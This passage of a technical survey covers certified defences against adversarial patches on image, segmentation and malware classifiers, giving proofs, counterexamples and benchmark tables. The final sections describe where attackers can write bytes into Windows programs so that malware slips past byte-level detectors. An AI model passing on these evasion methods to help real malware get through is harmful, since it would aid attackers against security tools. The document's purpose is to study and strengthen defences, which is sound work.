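The proof works for any set of regions that the masks cover, so the defence isn't limited to squares. A rectangle that covers 1% of a 224 × 224 image has at most 502 pixels but could be anything from a compact block to a thin line across the picture. Xiang and colleagues showed that six shapes (height × width) are enough to contain all such rectangles: 5 × 224, 12 × 83, 23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5. For example, a rectangle 6 to 12 pixels high fits inside the 12 × 83 shape because it can be at most 83 pixels wide (6 × 84 is 504, which exceeds the limit).

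The defence then builds masks for all six shapes and runs the same algorithm. It certified 49.8% of 500 ImageNet images against any rectangle covering 1% of the image, compared with 68.2% against squares of the same area. Using masks for all six shapes removes the weakness to wide patches that Metzen and Yatsura found in voting over vertical strips.

Several patches are harder. Treating them as one large patch, which Xiang and colleagues considered for PatchGuard, works poorly when they are far apart.

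PatchCleanser instead hides each patch with its own mask. Against K patches, the first round uses every combination of K masks, so at least one combination hides all the patches. The second round adds another K masks, and the certificate requires correct labels under every combination of 2K masks. With 36 masks, going from one patch to two increases the first round from 36 masked copies of the image to 666. Certification would require 66,711 copies, one for every set of one to four masks, which is about 100 times as many as for one patch.

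Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of 500 ImageNet images against two patches that each cover 1% of the image, and 63.2% against a single patch that covers 2%. Clean accuracy was 83.8% in both cases. The total patch area is the same, but with two patches the classifier has to recognise the object with four regions hidden instead of two.

### Images with several labels

A multi-label classifier should report every object class in an image, such as the people, dog and bicycle in a street scene. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extended certified recovery to this task by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. It applies PatchCleanser to each question, using the same masked copies of the image for all of them.

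The usual measures are precision, the share of reported labels that are correct, and recall, the share of correct labels that the classifier reports. For each image, Jacob and colleagues count a label that is present as found only if its "yes" has a certificate. Otherwise they assume that the attacker removes it. They also assume that the attacker can add any absent label whose "no" has no certificate. If T is the number of certified present labels, F the number of absent labels without a certificate and N the number of present labels without one, then

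certified precision = T / (T + F) and certified recall = T / (T + N).

Both are lower bounds on performance under attack. They can be too low, because they are calculated as if the attacker could defeat every uncertified label at once. Suppose none of the three labels in the street scene has a certificate. A patch in the bottom left corner might remove "dog" and "bicycle", but removing "people" would require a patch near the top. A single patch can't be in both places, so at least one label survives and certified recall is 1/3 instead of zero.

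Jacob and colleagues apply the finer version of the PatchCleanser proof. For each mask, they count the labels that the classifier gets wrong under any pair of masks that includes it. All other labels are safe from a patch that the mask covers. The highest count across all masks is therefore an upper limit on how many labels one patch can change. They calculate this limit separately for missing labels and false labels. This is cautious because the worst patch position for one may not be the worst for the other.

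PatchDEMUX was tested on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 possible labels, with patches covering about 2% of the image. Average precision summarises precision across levels of recall. On clean images, the undefended transformer had an average precision of 91.1% and PatchDEMUX had 85.3%. PatchDEMUX's certified average precision was 41.8% when the attacker could defeat all uncertified labels at once, and 44.9% when the patch had to be in one place. At 50% certified recall, its certified precision was 56.0%.

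These figures aren't comparable with the 62.1% on ImageNet, which is a share of images. MS-COCO scenes also contain many small objects that a mask can hide completely. Results were better on PASCAL VOC, which has only 20 labels: average precision was 92.6% on clean images and 56.0% certified.

The network predicts all 80 labels for each masked copy at once, so checking 80 labels takes less than 80 times as long as checking one. The median time on MS-COCO was 5.7 seconds per image, compared with 1.5 seconds for a single label and 0.03 seconds without a defence. The additional time comes from the second round, because with 80 labels the masked copies are more likely to give conflicting predictions for at least one.

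## Making masked defences more accurate and cheaper, 2023-2026

PatchCleanser's proof holds for any base classifier, so a defender can retrain or rebuild the network without weakening the guarantee. An image can be certified only if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues trained their network on images with random squares blanked out. However, most random squares hide nothing important, while a single pair of masks that causes an error is enough to prevent certification.

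### Training on the most damaging masks

Saha and colleagues searched during training for pairs of masks that cause a high loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Nine masks of 100 × 100 pixels are enough to ensure that at least one covers a 39 × 39 patch anywhere in a 224 × 224 image, of which the patch takes up 3%. Finding the pair with the highest loss would take 45 predictions per training image, 9 with one mask and 36 with two.

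Greedy Cutout approximates this search in two rounds. It tries each of the nine masks alone and keeps the most damaging one. It then adds each mask to that one in turn and trains the network on the most damaging combination. This takes at most 18 predictions. With 36 masks, it would take 72, compared with 666 for the full search.

The search can miss the worst pair of masks. Suppose a network recognises a dog from either its head or its tail, so hiding only one does little harm. If a mask over the legs does slightly more harm, the search picks the legs first and never tries the head and tail together. This makes the training a little less effective, but the certificate is still valid because certification checks every pair.

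Greedy Cutout raised a vision transformer's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3% against patches covering 3% of the image. For 2% patches, *CertMask* lists a variant of Greedy Cutout at 64.9% certified and 82.4% clean accuracy. The variant certified more images than the original PatchCleanser but labelled fewer clean images correctly.

### Road signs

Training matters far more when a small symbol decides the label. Saxena and colleagues certified almost none of their German road signs with two normally trained networks, because one mask could hide the symbol.

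They then trained both networks on images covered by pairs of the defence's own 36 masks. One mask in each pair came from anywhere on the grid. The other came from the central 16 positions half the time and from anywhere otherwise, so it landed in the centre about 72% of the time. This training used no unmasked images. The table gives results on 2,000 test images, with patches covering 2.4% of the image.

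| Network | Training | Clean accuracy, defended | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack, undefended | Accuracy under attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five convolutional layers | Normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Five convolutional layers | Mask-aware | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Mask-aware | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

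The 60.0% holds against every patch in the threat model, while the 85.7% covers only the patches the team tried, which did not target the defence. The retrained ResNet-50's true robustness is therefore between the two, a range of 26 points compared with 70 before. The team also made new patches for each network, so the rise from 74.6% to 85.7% partly reflects how hard each network was to attack.

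With normal training, the defence lowered ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 74.6%. The network misclassified so many masked copies that masking caused more errors than the patches did.

The 55-point gain is measured against a network that had never trained on masked images. PatchCleanser's recipe includes such training, which had already produced a similar gain on house numbers. Saxena and colleagues did not compare their masks with random squares, so most of the gain may come from training on partly hidden signs rather than from their choice of masks. They also trained each network only once per setting.

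### When the patch can cover the deciding detail

Training can't make every image certifiable. Suppose three signs are identical except that they read 11, 71 and 77, and a patch can cover one digit. An attacker can turn the 11 into an exact copy of the 71. A defence that reads the genuine 71 correctly must also read the altered 11 as 71, so it can't certify the 11. A patch can also turn the 71 into the 77 and vice versa, so a defence that reads all three signs correctly can't certify any of them.

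Certified detection has the same limit unless the defence raises false alarms. To certify the 11, it would have to raise a false alarm on the genuine 71 or misread it.

Real photographs of signs differ in more than their digits, so a network can still learn to label signs whose centre is hidden. Saxena and colleagues say that their preference for central masks forces the network to rely on peripheral cues. Such a cue might be the edge of a digit that the mask leaves visible, or a feature of the background that happens to occur with certain signs in this dataset. The certificate is valid for a test photograph in either case, but certified accuracy would probably fall on roads where the background cue doesn't hold. A separate figure for speed-limit signs after mask-aware training would help to show how much the network depends on such cues, but Saxena and colleagues do not give one.

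Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, try to remove the need to know the patch size. Their method starts with large masks and shrinks them until double masking no longer finds a consistent label, then takes the patch size to be between the last two mask sizes. They assume that the patch covers no more than a quarter of the image, partly because many objects in common datasets are smaller than that.

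This estimate also relies on the assumption that any visible pixel of the patch is enough to mislead the classifier. An attacker can violate that assumption with a patch whose outer pixels have little effect. The estimate may then be too small, and masks based on it may not cover the whole patch. PatchCleanser's theorem would no longer apply, so the method doesn't give a guarantee against patches of unknown size.

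### Masking features instead of pixels

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole network again for every mask. *PatchCURE* runs the early layers once, masks the features they produce, and reruns only the later layers for each mask. This works if the patch has corrupted only a few of those features, so the early layers need small receptive fields.

In an ordinary vision transformer, attention in the first layer can spread an adversarial patch's influence to every token. *PatchCURE* divides the tokens into fixed groups and allows attention only within each group during the early layers. A corrupted token can therefore affect only its own group through these layers, however many there are. In the later layers, attention connects the whole image.

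Let g be the early layers and h the later ones, so that the complete network computes h(g(x)). If a mask m\* hides every group that the patch touches, then

g(x′) ⊙ m\* = g(x) ⊙ m\*.

This is the equation in PatchCleanser's proof, with features in place of pixels. The rest of the proof carries over, and an image is certified if h(g(x) ⊙ m ⊙ m′) = y for every pair of feature masks.

The shape of the groups determines how much each mask must hide. A 224 × 224 image has 14 × 14 tokens, each 16 pixels wide, and a patch 32 pixels wide can touch three columns of them. If each group is one column, a mask must hide three of the 14 columns, or 21% of the features. If each group is two columns wide, the patch can touch two groups, so the mask must hide four columns, or 29%. With groups of 2 × 2 tokens, the mask must hide a block of 4 × 4 tokens, or only 8%, but the early layers then process only 32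 × 32 pixels of the image in each group.

The table gives results on ImageNet with 2% patches. The transformer has 12 attention layers, and the second column shows how many of them come before the masks.

| Groups of tokens | Layers before masking | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | none | 83.7% | 0% | 192 |
| Two columns | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 190 |
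| One column | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182 |
| 2 × 2 blocks | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158 |
| Two columns | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58 |
| Two columns | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34 |
| Two columns | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 20 |
| One column | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8 |
| 2 × 2 blocks | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2 |

If all 12 layers run before the masks are applied, only an average and a simple linear classifier have to be repeated, and the defence is almost as fast as the undefended network. If no layers run before the masks, the method reduces to PatchCleanser, apparently with masks shaped like the groups.

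With two-column groups, moving the masks later in the network lowers certified accuracy only from 47.8% to 44.2% and makes the defence almost ten times faster. The much larger gap between 47.8% and 61.6% comes from the shape of the masks, since both figures are for masks on the input. Small square masks certify the most images when applied to the input, but they lose this advantage when applied after all the layers, because groups of 32 × 32 pixels show too little of the object. With these groups, the network labels only 72.7% of images correctly, even without a defence.

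*PatchCURE* is most useful when speed matters. When slower speeds are acceptable, a defender can also speed up ordinary PatchCleanser by using fewer masks. One such version certified 55.1% of images at 12.5 images per second, which is more accurate and faster than the one-column version with masks on the input.

Double masking appears to explain much of the improvement over earlier fast defences. When *PatchCURE* applied it to the features of BagNet, the network that PatchGuard uses, it certified 44.1% of images at 115 images per second, compared with PatchGuard's 26.0% at 177 images per second. Newer training probably accounts for some of the difference, because PatchCURE's BagNet was also more accurate than PatchGuard's without a defence. The transformer mainly improved clean accuracy, from 65.4% with BagNet to 78.3% with the fastest transformer version.

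All these speeds are for clean images. An attacker who forces a second round slows PatchCleanser but hardly slows the fastest versions of *PatchCURE*, because each extra prediction takes them little time.

The wide masks work less well with larger patches and small details. The fastest version lost certified accuracy most quickly as patches grew. On photographs of house numbers, the version with two-column groups and six early layers had 95.7% clean accuracy but only 33.8% certified accuracy, probably because a mask four columns wide can easily hide a digit. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.3%.

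*PatchCURE* can also use a single round of feature masks to detect attacks. In this mode, its fastest version certified detection for 64.7% of ImageNet images at 197 images per second. An ordinary transformer with masks on the input certified 74.3% but processed 2.5 images per second.

### CertMask and its single round of masks

*CertMask*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, reports a larger improvement with only one round of masks. Its reported certified accuracy on ImageNet against 2% patches is 75.5%, compared with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, and its clean accuracy is 84.5%. However, the published proof does not support the 75.5% as a certified recovery figure.

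The method arranges its masks so that k of them hide any given patch. It labels one copy of the image for each mask and then chooses an answer:

1. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree and some class has exactly k votes, it returns that class.
3. Otherwise, it returns the most common label.

Step 2 suits an attack that gives the wrong label to every copy showing the patch, so only the k copies that hide it keep the right label. But an attacker doesn't have to change the label of every copy that shows the patch.

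Suppose there are ten masks, k is 2, and the classifier labels all ten masked copies of a clean photograph "dog". An attacker then adds a patch. Two of the masks hide it, so those two copies are still labelled "dog". The attacker changes seven of the other eight labels to "cat", which leaves three votes for "dog" and seven for "cat". No class has exactly two votes, so step 3 returns "cat".

The attacker can also exploit step 2 directly. If five of the eight labels become "cat", two become "fox" and one stays "dog", then "fox" is the only class with exactly two votes, so the defence returns "fox".

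Whether a patch can produce these labels depends on the network, but a certificate has to rule them out. They seem plausible, because a mask that hides nearly all of a patch may restore the correct label, which would give the true class more than k votes without any effort by the attacker.

The four theorems in *CertMask* do not address this problem. One states when a mask hides a patch completely, two give a minimum number of masks, and the last compares one arrangement with that minimum. None refers to the classifier's labels or the rule for choosing a label. The abstract nevertheless claims a proof that the coverage condition is sufficient for certification. Neither the conference paper nor its extended version proves that the rule returns the correct label, and neither defines the check used to calculate the certified accuracy figures. The conference paper links to the extended version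 but not to any code.

The counterexamples above are original to this report. There appears to be no published analysis of the rule and no response from the CertMask team to these objections.

If the method's certificate requires only correct labels under single masks, a different rule for choosing the label would not fix it. The two lawn photographs, one of dogs and one of cats, show this, even when six masks hide each patch instead of one. Zhou and colleagues likewise state the condition for recovery in terms of pairs of masks.

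Requiring exactly k votes has another weakness. By *CertMask*'s first theorem, a mask still hides a patch whose centre lies on the border of the area it covers. Neighbouring areas share their borders, so more than k masks hide a patch centred there. Even if an attacker changes the labels from all the other masks, the true class then has too many votes for step 2, and step 3 can return the wrong class.

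### What the 75.5% can measure

The results in *CertMask* appear to come from testing masks one at a time. For 3% patches, *CertMask* reports the same clean accuracy of 82.0% and certified accuracy of 78.6% whether one mask or six identical masks hide each patch, because identical masks produce identical copies of the image. When the six masks are in different places, certified accuracy falls to 74.0%. This drop would be expected if an image counts as certified only when the classifier labels it correctly under each mask applied alone, since more distinct masks give the classifier more chances to fail.

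An image qualifies for certified detection if the model labels it correctly whichever single mask is applied. The 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that *PatchCURE* lists for detection with an ordinary transformer and patches of the same size. *CertMask* therefore most plausibly measured how many images would qualify for certified detection. If so, it improves on the earlier figure by about one point, not 13. If it were used as a detector that raises an alarm at any disagreement, its clean accuracy would also be 75.5% instead of 84.5%, counting false alarms as errors.

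The results for large patches are harder to explain. *CertMask* reports a certified accuracy of around 66.8% as patches grow to 130 pixels across, about a third of the image. A mask must be at least as large as the patch it hides, but in a separate test of mask size, certified accuracy fell to about 62% with masks of only 120 pixels.

The claim of lower cost also needs qualification. *CertMask* compares a single round, whose cost grows in proportion to the number of masks, with PatchCleanser's two rounds, whose worst-case cost grows with the square of that number. But the two defences use very different numbers of masks. For a 224 × 224 image, a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks arranged three deep horizontally and two deep vertically, *CertMask*'s formula gives

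⌈3 · 224 / (48 − 32)⌉ × ⌈2 · 224 / (48 − 32)⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks.

Each mask needs its own prediction. PatchCleanser with 36 masks never needs more than 666.

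## Certifying an input that may already have been altered, 2022-2026

Published certified accuracies are measured on clean test images with known labels. A deployed system receives an image x̂, which may be the original image x or a version an attacker has already patched, and the operator has no separate copy of x for comparison.

A certificate on the received image x̂ would have to guarantee that D(x̂) = D(x), meaning that the defended model D gives x̂ the same label it would have given the unseen original x. The guarantee does not involve the correct label y, which nobody knows at this stage.

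### The original is one patch away

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) showed that a recovery certificate can give this guarantee if the defence computes it on the received image. If the received image x̂ differs from the original x only inside a region P, then writing the original pixels back into P would turn x̂ into x. The original is therefore in A(x̂), the set of images one patch away from x̂. If the certification test succeeds on x̂, every image in A(x̂), including x, has the same label as x̂.

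The test must be valid for any input, altered or not, and must work without the correct label. The vote-margin rule meets both requirements because it only counts votes. On CIFAR-10, with strips 4 pixels wide, a 5 × 5 patch can touch 8 of the 32 strips. If a received image has 25 votes for "ship" and 7 for "truck", a patch can have changed at most 8 of them. The original therefore had at least 17 votes for "ship" and at most 15 for "truck", so it would also have been classified as "ship".

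An attacker can still remove the certificate without changing the label. If the original has 26 votes for "ship" and 6 for "truck", a patch that switches Δ = 8 votes leaves 18 to 14. The label is still right, but the lead is now 4, and certification requires more than 2Δ = 16. For every patched version to keep a certificate, the original needs a lead of more than 4Δ, because the patch can remove 2Δ and more than 2Δ must remain. Zhou and colleagues call this round-trip certification. It is impossible in this example, because 4Δ is 32 and even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 32.

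A detection certificate for x̂ doesn't guarantee that the original image had the same label. If all the masked copies of x̂ agree with its label, any image in A(x̂) with a different label would set off the alarm. The original therefore either had the same label or would have set off the alarm itself. For example, Huang and colleagues altered a photograph of a mud turtle so that it was classified as a "terrapin", but the unaltered photograph would have set off the alarm.

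### A vote for every pixel

Yatsura and colleagues worked on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "building" to every pixel. A narrow strip is a poor basis for this because the network must also label every pixel outside it. Their method, Demasked Smoothing, spreads the visible parts across the image. It divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five copies. The first copy shows only columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the second shows only columns 2, 7, 12 and so on. An inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of images, reconstructs the hidden columns. An ordinary segmentation network then labels each reconstruction, and each pixel gets the class with the most votes.

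A patch overlaps at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two of the five copies. If all five agree on a pixel, at least three still agree after any attack, and the pixel keeps its class. With K copies, of which a patch can affect at most T, the same argument requires K ≥ 2T + 1. The proof makes no assumptions about the two networks, so a defender can use existing ones without retraining.

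For detection, Demasked Smoothing uses vertical bands as a covering mask set. It certifies a pixel if the pixel's class is the same in the complete image and in every reconstructed copy.

Yatsura and colleagues tested the method on ADE20K, a scene dataset with 150 classes. On average, they certified detection for 63% of pixels against patches covering 1% of the image, and recovery for 46% against patches covering 0.5%. Both figures count only correctly classified pixels.

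Detection leaves the segmentation unchanged, but on clean images another 20% of pixels were classified correctly and still set off a false alarm. In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues listed this method among the defences whose clean performance is measured without counting such alarms. Recovery instead reduced the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 53% to 25%. Large areas account for much of the 46%. On average across classes, the method certified only 13% of a class's pixels, compared with 41% for classes that tend to fill more than a fifth of the picture, such as sky and road.

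Certified recovery depended heavily on inpainting. On 200 images with another segmentation network, filling the hidden columns with black instead of inpainting them lowered the share of pixels with certified recovery from 47% to 19%.

The 63% and 46% are also results for clean images. To estimate how often a received image could be certified, Yatsura and colleagues certified clean images against two patches, because the received image may already differ from the original by one patch and its certificate must cover any change by one more. Two patches can affect 2T copies, so K must be at least 4T + 1, which is nine for column masks. They tested this only with patches covering 0.1% of the image, and certified 42% of pixels.

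The margin rule can still certify a received image after a patch has changed some of the votes. If all nine copies agree on the original and a patch changes two votes, the count becomes 7 to 2, and the lead of 5 is still more than 2T = 4. Requiring all nine copies to agree would not work on the received image, because a patch that changed one vote would remove the certificate.

### Why PatchCleanser's test fails on attacked images

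Masking defences label more clean images correctly than votes over strips, so they would be a better basis for such certificates. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues proved in *MRCert* that PatchCleanser's certification test cannot do the job. Xiang and colleagues defined that test with the correct label, which is unknown for a received image. The natural substitute is the raw label f(x̂), which the base classifier gives the complete image:

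f(x̂ ⊙ m ⊙ m′) = f(x̂) for every m and m′ in M.

Suppose a clean image x passes this test, and x′ is a patched version with a different raw label. Some mask m\* hides the whole patch, so x′ ⊙ m\* = x ⊙ m\*. Since x passed, this shared masked image has the label f(x). That label differs from f(x′), so x′ fails the test.

PatchCleanser still returns the right label for x′, but it can't certify that label. Using more masks in the same test doesn't help, because repeating m\* always produces the copy that fails. Dropping the comparison with the raw label and requiring only that the masked copies agree with one another helps little. That test could succeed if every mask happened to disable the patch, but it would fail if the patch still worked in even one copy.

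### Different tests for clean and patched images

MRCert uses the raw label only if the received image appears to be clean. It chooses its answer as follows:

1. If every copy with two masks has the raw label, return the raw label.
2. Otherwise, look for a mask c such that the label of x̂ ⊙ c stays the same whichever two masks are added. If there is one, return that label.
3. Otherwise, look for two different masks whose combined copy keeps its label whichever two masks are added. If there are such masks, return that label.
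4. Otherwise, return the raw label.

Step 2 is for images with one harmful patch, which c has apparently hidden, and step 3 is for images with two. The received image gets a certificate if it meets either of these conditions:

- f(x̂ ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂ ⊙ m₃) = f(x̂) for every choice of three masks.
- Some mask a satisfies f(x̂ ⊙ a ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂ ⊙ m₃) = f(x̂ ⊙ a) for every choice of the other three.

An attacked image can meet the second condition because the comparison is with its label after a has hidden the patch.

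To prove that the second condition is enough, let y be the label of x̂ ⊙ a. Take any image z in A(x̂), and let b be a mask that hides the region where z and x̂ differ. Any copy of z that includes a, b and at most two other masks is identical to the same copy of x̂, so its label is y. MRCert can then return only y for z:

- In step 1, the copy with masks a and b has the raw label, so the raw label is y.
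- In step 2, adding a and b to the chosen mask doesn't change its label, so that label is y.
- In step 3, adding a and b to the two chosen masks doesn't change their label either, so it is again y.
- MRCert never reaches step 4, because a and b pass the test in step 3. If they are the same mask, it passes step 2.

Since x̂ and the original are both in A(x̂), both get the label y. The proof for the first condition is similar but needs only b. The published proof omits the case where a mask other than a or b passes step 2 or 3 first, but the argument here covers it.

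Step 2 has to add two masks because z may differ from the original in two patches. If it added only one, the chosen mask might hide neither patch, and the added mask could hide at most one if the patches were far apart. The remaining patch could then keep every label wrong, and the wrong label would pass.

A clean image is round-trip certified if f(x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂ ⊙ m₃ ⊙ m₄) = f(x) for every choice of four masks. The mask that hides any patch the attacker adds can then be one of the four. PatchCleanser needs the same condition to recover from two patches.

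The paper defines the certificate in two slightly different ways, and only the version in its theorem supports this guarantee. The theorem accepts either condition for any image, as above. The formal definition accepts the second condition only if the label came from step 2, so an attacker could remove the certificate with a patch that leaves every two-mask copy correct but changes the label of a three-mask copy.

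### Results on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with *PatchCURE*, which masks features partway through the network, and with a vote over strips 19 pixels wide. The vote came from Zhou and colleagues' earlier system CrossCert, with Yatsura and colleagues' reasoning added. MRCert and *PatchCURE* used the same trained network. These are the results on clean images:

| Patch | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified |
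|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | Vote over strips | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 × 16 | *PatchCURE* | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 × 16 | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 × 32 | Vote over strips | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 × 32 | *PatchCURE* | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 × 32 | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert leads in the last column by 8.2 points for the smaller patch and 3.5 for the larger. But on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 pixels, the vote was slightly ahead against 32 × 32 patches, with 28.6% to 28.2% for MRCert.

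Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet photographs, running 150 optimisation steps from each of 80 random starts. With 16 × 16 patches, the raw label was wrong for 85.4% of the patched images. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of these, and *PatchCURE* did so for none, as the proof implies. With 32 × 32 patches, every raw label was wrong, and MRCert certified 24.8%.

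The 35.1% leaves out the images whose raw label was still correct. Across all 500 patched images, MRCert certified 44.2%, above the 38.7% it guarantees on the full test set. The 24.8% for larger patches is also above the guaranteed 15.6%. The attack targeted the base network and ignored MRCert's rules, so an attacker trying to remove certificates could probably lower both figures.

### What the extra masks cost

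MRCert's clean accuracy is almost the same as *PatchCURE*'s, but its ordinary certified accuracy is 6 points lower for the smaller patch and 14 points lower for the larger. MRCert requires a clean image to keep its label under three masks instead of two. It also recovered fewer of the attacked images, with or without a certificate. It returned the correct label for 49.0% of images attacked with 32 × 32 patches, compared with 62.2% for *PatchCURE*.

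Four masks can hide most of the picture, or all of it if the patches are large. The network has 14 columns of features, and a 16-pixel patch can touch two of them, so four masks can hide eight columns. A 32-pixel patch can touch three, so four masks can hide 12. For a 48-pixel patch, they can hide all 14, which explains why *PatchCURE* could not certify any image against two patches of that size. MRCert has the same round-trip condition, so it has the same limit.

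Certification by voting has a similar limit. A 48-pixel patch touches 66 strips, so round-trip certification would require a lead of more than 264 votes, but there are only 224.

Certifying the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues consider this comparable to earlier defences, citing 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser. They also outline an extension to N patches, which would need up to 2N masks for round-trip certification, but they have not proved or tested it.

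### A certified label can be wrong

A certificate on a received image guarantees only that the system would have given the original image the same label. If the system mistakes a husky for a wolf, it may return "wolf" with a certificate, whether or not anyone has added a patch. An attacker can exploit this by looking for objects that the system already mislabels.

Zhou and colleagues use this to argue against voting, which misclassifies 28.6% of clean ImageNet images, compared with 18.7% for MRCert. However, those rates include images without a certificate. To decide whether to trust a certified label, an operator would need to know how often certified labels are wrong, but the published accuracies count only the correct ones.

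## Files and byte sequences, 2023-2026

Malware detection was one of the first fields outside images to use patch certificates. A static malware detector classifies a program as malicious or benign without running it. MalConv, a convolutional network from 2018, reads up to 2 MB of a file's raw bytes, so an attacker can influence its output with bytes that don't affect what the program does.

### Where an attacker can write

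A Windows program begins with headers, which include a table of where each section of code, data or other content lies in the file. Windows ignores any bytes after the last section, called the overlay, when it loads the program (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026, *EXE-Bench*), so an attacker can append anything there. Attackers can also overwrite most of an obsolete header at the start of the file, fill unused gaps between sections, or insert new content and correct the table so that the program still runs.

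Small insertions can let malware evade detection. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) inserted 2,048 bytes between the headers and the first section of each of 500 malicious programs, using a genetic algorithm to choose the bytes. MalConv's detection rate fell from 94.2% to 35.6%.

These changes resemble adversarial image patches, since each fills a contiguous region with arbitrary content. But overwriting code at random usually breaks the program, so in this respect the attacker has less freedom than with an image. A certificate that allows any content anywhere also covers broken programs, so it may understate the detector's robustness to working malware.

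### Counting windows

The vote over image strips carries over to files, with consecutive windows of w bytes in place of the strips. An attacker who overwrites a run of p neighbouring bytes can touch at most

Δ = ⌈(p − 1)/w⌉ + 1 windows.

To prove this, suppose the run starts r bytes into a window, where r is between 0 and w − 1. Its last byte lies r + p − 1 bytes after the start of that window, so the run reaches ⌊(r + p − 1)/w⌋ further windows, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This number is largest when r = w − 1, because the run's first byte is then the last byte of a window and the other p − 1 bytes spread over ⌈(p − 1)/w⌉ more.

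Suppose a malicious file of 20,480 bytes is cut into 40 windows of 512 bytes. An attacker who changes a run of 1,500 bytes can affect at most ⌈1,499/512⌉ + 1 = 4 windows. If ties count as malware, the vote-margin rule requires a lead of 2Δ = 8, so 24 votes for malware against 16 are enough. The attacker can at most bring the vote to 20 each, and the file still counts as malware.

Image strips usually start at every pixel, but these windows don't overlap. Starting a window at every byte would take 20,480 predictions, and the run would affect 2,011 of them, or 9.8%. Separate windows take 40 predictions, 1/512 as many, and the run affects 4 of them, or 10%.

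### Insertions and appended content

The count fails if the attacker inserts bytes instead of overwriting them. If the attacker inserts one byte at the start of the 40-window file, every original byte moves one place. Each window then loses its last byte to the next one, so all 40 votes might change.

An insertion whose length is a multiple of w does much less damage. The later windows shift position but keep the same contents, so their votes don't change, and the order of the windows doesn't affect how the votes are counted.

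Appending content does not shift the existing content. It can fill the rest of a partly filled last window and change that window's vote, which cuts the lead by up to two. Every other window it occupies is new and adds at most one vote for the rival. The appended content occupies at most Δ windows, at most one of which existed before, so the lead falls by at most Δ + 1.

However, an attacker can append more bytes to a program than it originally had, whereas a sticker doesn't change the size of a photograph. If the new windows outnumber the old ones and all vote "benign", the program is classified as benign even if every original window voted "malicious".

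### DRSM

*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024; first posted in March 2023) used MalConv as the base classifier for such a vote. The defence pads or cuts every file to 2 MB and divides it into 4 to 24 equal windows. It uses the looser count ⌈p/w⌉ + 1, which is one too high when p is one more than a multiple of w and correct otherwise.

A run of overwritten bytes no longer than one window touches at most two windows. The certified accuracies below are for runs up to this length, so the maximum size of change depends on the window length in each row. On its own, MalConv had a clean accuracy of 98.6%.

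| Number of windows | Window size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.8% | 40.9% |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.9% | 46.2% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.2% |
| 20 | 102 KB | 91.2% | 52.7% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.2% | 54.0% |

Smaller windows look less attractive when the size of the change is held roughly constant. Against runs of about 240 to 250 KB, 24 windows certify 45.1% of files and eight windows certify 40.9%, but clean accuracy is more than seven points lower with 24 windows.

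Small files probably account for much of the gap between clean and certified accuracy. DRSM ignores windows that contain only padding, and a certificate against two changed windows needs a lead of at least four votes. A certified file must therefore extend into at least four windows, which means it must be larger than 768 KB if DRSM uses eight windows, or 256 KB if it uses 24. A file that extends into only four windows can be certified only if it is malware and the vote is unanimous, because a benign file needs a lead of more than four votes.

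*DRSM* includes inserted bytes in its threat model, but its proof counts only the windows that a run of overwritten bytes touches. The certificate also covers appended content, since a lead of 2Δ is always at least Δ + 1, but it does not cover insertions that shift the rest of the file.

Saha and colleagues tested one such insertion, which extends the header at the start of the file. It succeeded against MalConv on 98% of 200 malicious files, and against DRSM on 72% with four windows and 78% with eight. They suggest that it succeeded because it shifts the bytes. With 16 or more windows it succeeded on at most 2%, but this result and their results for attacks that rewrite code throughout the file are only measurements, without a certified guarantee. One of the rewriting attacks, which moves instructions to new places, succeeded on 89.5% of files against MalConv and 1% against DRSM with 20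 windows. The team aimed its gradient attacks at the base classifier and did not test an attacker who deliberately spreads changes over every window.

### Aligning windows with sections

Gibert, Zizzo and Le certified a similar vote against overwriting and appending in 2023. The 2024 paper extended the certificate to insertions. Its windows are much smaller, from 512 to 4,096 bytes, and longer files have more of them. The base classifier is trained on one randomly placed window from each file at a time.

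The defence deals with shifting by padding the headers and every section with zeros until their lengths are multiples of the window size. A newly inserted section then occupies whole windows of its own. The other sections may start later in the file, but their windows' contents and votes stay the same.

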